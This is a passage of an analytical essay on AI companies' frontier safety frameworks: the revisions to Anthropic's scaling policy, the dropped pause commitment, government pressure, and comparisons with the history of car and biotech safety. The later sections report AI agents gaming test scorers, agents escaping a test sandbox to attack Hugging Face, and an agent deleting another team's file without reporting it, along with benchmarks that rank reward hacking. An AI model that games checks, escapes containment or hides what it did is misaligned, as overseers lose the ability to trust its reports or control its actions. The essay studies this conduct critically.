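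Unlike the 1974 pause, this one has no planned end. It may not need one if nearly everyone continues to think that a mirror bacterium would be useless as well as dangerous, since most of the benefits come from mirror molecules. The pause will be harder to hold if research on mirror drugs brings the last steps within reach of a single laboratory, because one that ignored the call could then do the harm alone.

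## Have AI companies' safety commitments spread and held?

Biologists lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, because nobody earns a living from them, but AI companies have promised to hold back the products they make their money from. The best-known promise is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, and governments had begun to require them. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most striking part of its policy, an implied promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

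### If-then commitments

A company can't write detailed rules for an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic instead made if-then commitments. If a model turned out to have certain dangerous abilities, the company would need certain safeguards before it went further. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

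| Level | Models at this level | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be useful, such as Claude 2 | Basic security, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for ASL-3 abilities |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on their own to a limited extent | Security that would stop most thieves other than governments, attempts by experts to break the safeguards before release |
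| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Security matters because anyone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, has a copy of the model.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its models got ahead of its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this perhaps the policy's most notable feature. In a footnote to the policy, the company said it would measure a model's risk against a world without other companies' language models, so a rival's dangerous model would not justify releasing one of its own.

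When it reviewed the policy, Anthropic (2026) listed four effects it had hoped for. First, its staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and so finish them sooner. Second, other companies would adopt similar policies in a "race to the top", and these might turn into industry standards or laws. Third, when a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade companies and governments to act together. Fourth, governments would be ready to help by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone.

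Anthropic says that only the first two worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its engineers built *classifiers*, programs that screen questions and answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched the ASL-3 safeguards on in May 2025. But the thresholds proved vague. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer trials in real laboratories gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic was left with a weak case to present to other companies and to governments, and the governments were more interested in economic growth anyway.

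### From one framework to twelve

A document like the RSP is called a *frontier safety framework*. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic says both followed "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. By March 2025, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had counted twelve such frameworks.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) covers all twelve frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eleven included measures to protect model weights. Nine gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Meta, for example, wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk.

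Some laws now require safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims, and the European Union's code of practice asks companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The requirement to comply matters most, because a company that breaks its own framework can then be breaking the law. But each company still writes its own framework and can revise it, so these laws make it hard to have no framework but do much less to keep one strict. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so much of its RSP remains voluntary.

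### Was it Anthropic's doing?

The idea came from outside Anthropic. METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic thanked the group for "substantial advice" in its first policy. ARC Evals had also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, so it could have taken the idea to OpenAI if Anthropic had turned it down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, also knew each other, and both had worked at OpenAI.

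Governments were also pressing AI companies to make safety commitments. The White House obtained voluntary ones from leading companies in July 2023. Britain then asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November, to help them share good practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have faced this pressure even without Anthropic's example.

The dates of the later frameworks are even clearer evidence of governments' influence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more companies signed up later. METR's August 2024 study covered only three frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the month of the Paris summit. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December, so the spread stopped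 soon after the deadline.

Many developers had still not published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments without publishing one, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. If companies had mainly been copying Anthropic to win customers or staff, new frameworks would probably have kept appearing after the deadline.

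Anthropic's influence is clearer in what the frameworks contain. The Seoul commitments asked companies to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. This is close to the design of the RSP, which Anthropic, a leading company, had already been using for eight months. Governments find it easier to ask for something that already exists. A fair guess is that the RSP brought the first few frameworks forward by a few months to a year and made the rest more alike. Internal records from OpenAI or from the officials who drafted the Seoul text could change that estimate a lot.

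Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way Anthropic influences its rivals. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for engineers, but the evidence comes from the head of the company that gets the credit.

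Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could lead rivals to overestimate the practice's importance, though they might still improve. Mowshowitz's bigger objection is that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy its safeguards but also encourages them to hurry by building ever more powerful models. If the leading companies' safeguards are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, the added speed does more harm than the copying does good. Amodei concedes this tension, since a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field.

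### Eight revisions

Anthropic always described the RSP as something it would revise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the latest version, lists eight updates since the original, the last four of them small. These are some of the changes that affected what the company had to do:

| Version | Date | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Doubled the time allowed between full rounds of tests to six months. |
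| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of employees from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop. |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the implied pause. Added regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals. |
| 3.1–3.4 | April–July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold twice. Let an oversight trust call for outside reviews. |

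Anthropic made the changes in versions 2.1 and 2.2 shortly before the original commitments would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It narrowed the security standard in the month the standard took effect.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so a rule built on levels was awkward. It also thought that the ASL-3 danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and less from the few employees capable of stealing a model. Both reasons are sensible, but a rule constrains a company only weakly if the company can rewrite it just before it becomes difficult to follow.

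### Why the pause went

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that language with a two-column table. The first column lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and the second lists those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt alone.

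The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all AI companies and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that the model won't lead to catastrophe, which would probably require security good enough to stop most governments from stealing it. Anthropic itself promises research projects on better security, central records of its AI development, tests of how Claude behaves, and published reports. These could all help, but a company could do all of this and still be unable to make the strong argument.

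Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In the two-firm game, the firm that unconditionally promises care is also at a disadvantage, because it earns less profit than its rival. Anthropic goes further and argues that its pause could make everyone else less safe.

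That argument assumes that other companies would ignore the pause and that the world would be better off with Anthropic near the front than without it. Neither assumption is easy to check, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing both. The company itself wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". But Anthropic couldn't provide some of the safeguards on its own. It cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security able to withstand the most capable governments' top-priority attacks isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

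Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published on the blog of the research institute GovAI, report a second reason. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. A strict rule can make the people who apply it less honest about when it applies. (Boeing's engineers faced a similar temptation when they judged how dangerous a failure of their software would be.)

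### The old footnote and the new appendix

The pause always had an exception. A clause in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version widened this exception considerably. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It said it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but the clause was in a footnote, and most readers seem to have taken the pause as binding.

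Version 3.0 moved the conditions into an appendix, which remains in version 3.4 and covers three situations. In the first two rows, a *highly capable* model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
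| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

No promise to delay covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. It will also seldom have strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, and it admits that it often won't be able to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its managers.

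Much of the policy stayed in force. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse and promised to maintain or improve them whatever rivals did. It kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and yearly outside checks on whether it follows its procedures. It also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover public models and powerful models that only its staff use.

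### A broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of making the pause look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave that impression and didn't correct it, and they understand why some people now have less confidence in its other commitments. They also think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but admitting to a high risk in a report and defending the release anyway won't cause the same reaction.

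Their first view of the new policy was "rather negative", but it improved as they studied the details. They compare three options Anthropic had once the safeguards proved too hard. It could keep its promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to play down the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its models. They prefer the last option, because they would rather a company admit its limits than leave promises in place that it won't act on. They were also less worried than other critics about losing the pause, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever use it.

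Even so, they argue that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation. The company could also have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or a board vote before each major release, since neither depends on what rivals do.

Their verdict seems about right for the safeguards and slightly too favorable on the promise. Ford kept its safety features after it stopped advertising them in 1956, and Anthropic kept the protections it had already built. But Anthropic got credit for its promise for more than two years, then withdrew it before it ever forced the company to stop. Other companies could conclude that a bold promise about the distant future requires little sacrifice.

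### Other companies' exits

Anthropic's rivals had already allowed themselves to weaken their commitments if other developers didn't match them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind set a looser condition in its February 2025 revision, where it stated that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

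According to METR, Meta sets its danger thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a strict reading, Meta could release a model that crosses this line if a rival had already released one that can do the same thing. Anthropic ruled out this reasoning in its 2023 footnote.

Such clauses become weaker as the number of companies grows, because one careless developer can release all the others from their commitments. Suppose a company has five rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of keeping to a standard. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the company would have an excuse to relax its own standard about 41 percent of the time. OpenAI's version is the safest of these because the company has to announce and defend any change, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

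Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat as a reason to drop their own promises to pause, without publishing more about their risks in return. The existing clauses would make that easy to justify.

### Checking whether companies did what they said

Most checks so far have looked at documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on how well they set out to manage risk. The median score was about 18 percent, while a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent. This suggests that the race to the top has been slow, since a typical company could triple its score by copying what its rivals had already published. The evaluation also found the commitments so vague that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept them.

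Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed list of actions and scored 16 companies' conduct against it, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that keeps good security secret would score badly, so the scores partly measure openness.

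In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its compliance with its safety policy. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days late and, without updating the policy, had changed a test of how well models act on their own. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, and so might have missed dangerous abilities. In one area, the tests weren't designed to confirm the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than a minimal risk. It then relaxed several of the rules it hadn't met, including the deadline.

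Few companies volunteer a list like that, and the lapses were small. But Anthropic was reviewing itself, and it also judges whether it has met its new safety goals. One goal was to build a system at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The claim was based on a real test, which compared the system with bug bounties that ran from April to September. Other goals were easier. In the spring, Anthropic completed a goal to launch some ambitious security projects, then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

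The most thorough outside check came in November 2026 with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose that it had done so. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The RSP depends on this kind of judgment, and nobody outside the company could have challenged it with the same authority using only the public report.

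### A threshold reached

Days later, in an investor filing for its upcoming public share sale, Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the November 10 filing, in which the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself.

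Under version 3.4, a company-wide doubling of the pace of progress is enough if automation plausibly explains much of it. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods together make training 9 times as effective in a normal year. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective. Doubling what each researcher gets done may not be enough to double the pace, because research can become harder as the easy discoveries run out.

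The declaration is some evidence for Anthropic's claim that the old policy discouraged honesty. Once reaching the threshold no longer implied a pause, the company announced it based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. But the change also weakened the company's obligations. Under version 2.2, it would have had to halt unless its safeguards were strong enough to keep the risk acceptable, whereas version 3.4 mostly requires it to continue its safety projects and let outsiders review its reports.

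Anthropic did slow down soon afterwards, though no rule plainly required it. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models.

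If the leading companies are about three months apart, a six-week delay sacrifices half a typical lead. This weakens the argument that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. But short delays are the easiest to accept, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic chose when to begin the delay and can choose when to end it, and rivals have had only a few days to respond. Unlike Anthropic, the scientists who kept to the 1974 moratorium on DNA experiments could expect their competitors to wait too.

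### Pressure from Washington

The US government has punished Anthropic for seeking assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any limits, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

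These limits on military use weren't part of the RSP, which deals with catastrophic risks. But other developers could see that if a company insists on its own restrictions, it may lose customers to competitors, and a government can also discourage its contractors from dealing with the company.

In June 2026 the government instead pressed companies to restrict their releases. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026)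 argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

For those 19 days, the government enforced a halt, which no company's framework had yet led to. The government could stop a model immediately, regardless of what the developer's rivals were doing, but it didn't have to publish thresholds in advance or explain what safeguards would end the halt. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about how its testing framework works.

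## Do the older cases apply to AI developers?

AI companies' safety frameworks are at most three years old, too young to show whether they prevent harm. People who want to predict their effect therefore turn to older technologies. Written out, their argument has three premises:

- With cars, aircraft and encryption, one organization usually changed when a safeguard arrived, and seldom whether it arrived at all.
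- AI developers work under similar conditions.
- Nothing about AI is different enough to outweigh the similarities.

If all of this is true, a company like Anthropic can bring safeguards forward by months or a few years, and customers and governments will decide the rest.

The claim about older technologies is roughly right, but it has exceptions. IIHS got car makers to strengthen parts they would probably have left weak for years, because it could measure the weakness and buyers could choose another car. A company's influence depends on conditions like these, so a general resemblance between AI and an older technology isn't enough to show that the older case applies.

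### RAND's comparison

Vermeer, writing for RAND in 2024, compared generative AI with four technologies. These are the features that Vermeer considered most relevant to governing them:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
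| Physical parts that officials can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

(The last column describes genetic engineering at the time of the Asilomar conference.)

AI doesn't closely match any of the older technologies. As with nuclear technology, the most advanced work takes rare expertise and a lot of money, but the product is a file, as with encryption. Vermeer concluded that none of the four cases (nuclear technology, encryption, genetic engineering and the internet) is a perfect guide, and that the best one depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that officials can monitor, a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit it. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer would look to genetic engineering, and warns against repeating the fight over encryption exports. If the risks are small, private bodies could govern AI as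 they do the internet. One such body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, once refused to change its protocols to give the US government lawful access to messages.

Calls for restraint have had opposite results even within genetic engineering. Scientists kept to the 1974 pause on some DNA experiments, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, despite Chinese rules and public calls for a moratorium. Other researchers had known about his work and hadn't stopped it. Vermeer points out that by then more people had a stake in the field, commercial interests were larger, and the argument was about ethics as well as safety. AI development today looks more like gene editing in 2018 than like DNA research in Berg's small circle in 1974. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and even many of its signers ignored the call.

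Vermeer's comparison is less useful for judging single companies because it covers how governments and professions manage a whole technology. Vermeer chose the four examples mainly because influential people already wanted to model AI rules on them. They don't include cars or aircraft, where the evidence about individual firms is best.

### Five conditions that affect a company's influence

Researchers can estimate how many lives seat belts save because the police record fatal crashes, but there is no comparable record for AI. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 public reports of misbehavior by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of the reports negligible or minor and 3.4 percent severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well,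 so researchers can't use them to calculate an accident rate. A developer that halved its agents' accidents would struggle to prove it, so rivals and regulators would have less reason to copy what it did. This reduces a single developer's influence, but it also creates an opportunity for anyone who finds a trustworthy way to measure harm.

AI products also change much faster than cars. The security startup Gray Swan publishes a record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists five models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated between November 10 and 18, 2026. A new safeguard can reach most users within months, but rivals can catch up just as fast. A six-month head start saves only a tenth as many lives as a five-year one, so faster change usually reduces one company's influence.

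The small number of leading developers has the opposite effect, because each has a large share of the market and an agreement needs few signatures. But a conditional commitment works only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping to it, which is hard to do when most of the relevant work happens on private computers. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks every frontier company to let independent evaluators work inside the company. It would bar AI companies from owning the evaluators or making their pay depend on what they find. The next month Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access like an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything itself, because some of the information would help malicious actors or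 was commercially sensitive.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that these evaluators are independent, because many of them share staff and donors with the AI industry. For example, the evaluator Transluce reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 percent from donations by OpenAI employees. It took no money from the companies and gives donors no editorial control. But an Anthropic employee probably gains when Anthropic looks safe, whereas insurers lose money when cars crash. If rivals trust the evaluators anyway, each developer's influence is larger because there are few developers.

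Some AI safeguards are very easy to copy. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Any company could add such instructions, but they increased cheating in four models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a test in which cheating rose from 80 to 95 percent when a model was asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended. A three-point belt works in nearly any car, whereas an AI safeguard may work in one company's models and fail in another's. Easy copying increases a company's influence, provided that the company publishes its method and the method works elsewhere.

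The possibility of an irreversible failure has no close parallel in car safety. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that nobody can undo. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 4.9 percent. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 3.9 percent, but if it persuades all five to halve their risk, the chance falls to 2.5 percent. The possibility of such a disaster therefore increases the harm one careless company can do, even if the others are careful, and makes a company's effect on its rivals more valuable than its own restraint. A head start of six months could also matter enormously if the disaster would have happened during that time.

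### Does AI's speed break the comparison?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow work of reorganizing a business around those products. The historian Paul David found that electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

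If AI spreads as slowly as electric motors did, hospitals, employers and courts will have time to find and correct its faults, and one developer will matter about as much as one motor maker did.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they want many kinds of defense, and making models behave as intended is only one of them. On this view, a company achieves little by holding back a model, since people can use someone else's, and it could do more by helping hospitals or software projects withstand attacks.

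Others think this comparison is dangerously reassuring. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the idea is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls better governance and alignment research urgent. The argument from speed is that AI, unlike cars, already helps to build better versions of itself, so developers could go through several generations of models while regulators were still studying the first. This is no longer just hypothetical, since Anthropic declared in November that it had reached its threshold for automating AI research. However, Kapoor and colleagues point out that in their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

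Much of this disagreement depends on where the harm comes from, because slow adoption protects people only from harm that comes from using AI products. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the closed system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. The attack did not require any hospital or employer to adopt an AI product. Hugging Face disclosed it that same month, so outsiders could still respond, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only after the attack had happened.

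The older cases therefore seem to be a fair guide to the everyday harms of AI products but a poor guide to accidents during development, where a company's own precautions matter far more because nobody else can take them.

### A crash test for AI agents

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from their developers, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. Car buyers were in a similar position before crash ratings. Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 sets of tests, one of which measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating.

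Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version five times. An agent cheated if it tampered with the scoring, met the goal in a way that defeated its purpose or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. These are some of the results:

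| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is too wide to be due to chance, but small differences mean little because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Google's two results also show that a model's developer is a poor predictor of how that model will behave.

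The ranking also depends on the test. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates of 11.4 to 14.1 percent for the three OpenAI models and 7.8 and 9.1 percent for the two Anthropic models, the opposite of Gray Swan's order. The institute tested older models on different tasks, so the results don't conflict, but a buyer who saw only one set could draw the wrong conclusion about the companies.

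Cheating is also harder to measure than damage to a car. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta's researchers collected 169 records of agents at work, typically with only one cheating command among hundreds, and asked leading models to find the cheats. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false accusations. An agent that behaves well alone may also cheat in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated by themselves did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

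Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. That should make it harder for developers to improve only what is tested, as some car makers did, but it also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Gray Swan's finances are a bigger weakness. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, and OpenAI's models took the top four places. This doesn't show that the ranking is biased, but it raises a question about bias that IIHS never faced over Toyota.

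### Have rankings changed what developers do?

The tracker is too new to have changed any model it lists. Anthropic cut its cheating rate from 14.1 percent in Opus 5 to 4.1 percent in Opus 5.5 before Gray Swan published the ranking. Developers evidently had other reasons to reduce cheating, most obviously that customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or fakes its results. Some may also have seen similar results earlier in private evaluations.

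The closest thing to evidence is the order of events at OpenAI. Its models did worse than Anthropic's in the British government's published test in July, and its new models did best in Gray Swan's test that autumn. Public embarrassment may have helped, but so may the attack on Hugging Face, which happened the same month as the British test. Without internal records that give a ranking as the reason for a change, the order of events only weakly suggests that the ranking had an effect.

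A ranking seems most likely to work where bad behavior hurts the buyer, as cheating does. Gray Swan also tests how well models refuse to help with chemical and biological weapons, but the victims of those weapons would mostly be strangers to the buyer, like the victims of pollution from chemical plants. A poor score alone would therefore probably lose a developer few customers.

Gray Swan could test its own influence much as IIHS did when it crash-tested the side of the car it hadn't been rating. Gray Swan is preparing 12 more sets of tests with Nvidia, one of the developers it ranks. If it secretly ran some of them on every new model for a year, it could compare progress on the hidden and published tests. Faster progress on the published tests would be good evidence that developers were responding to the ranking, though it might also mean they were fixing only what the public could see.
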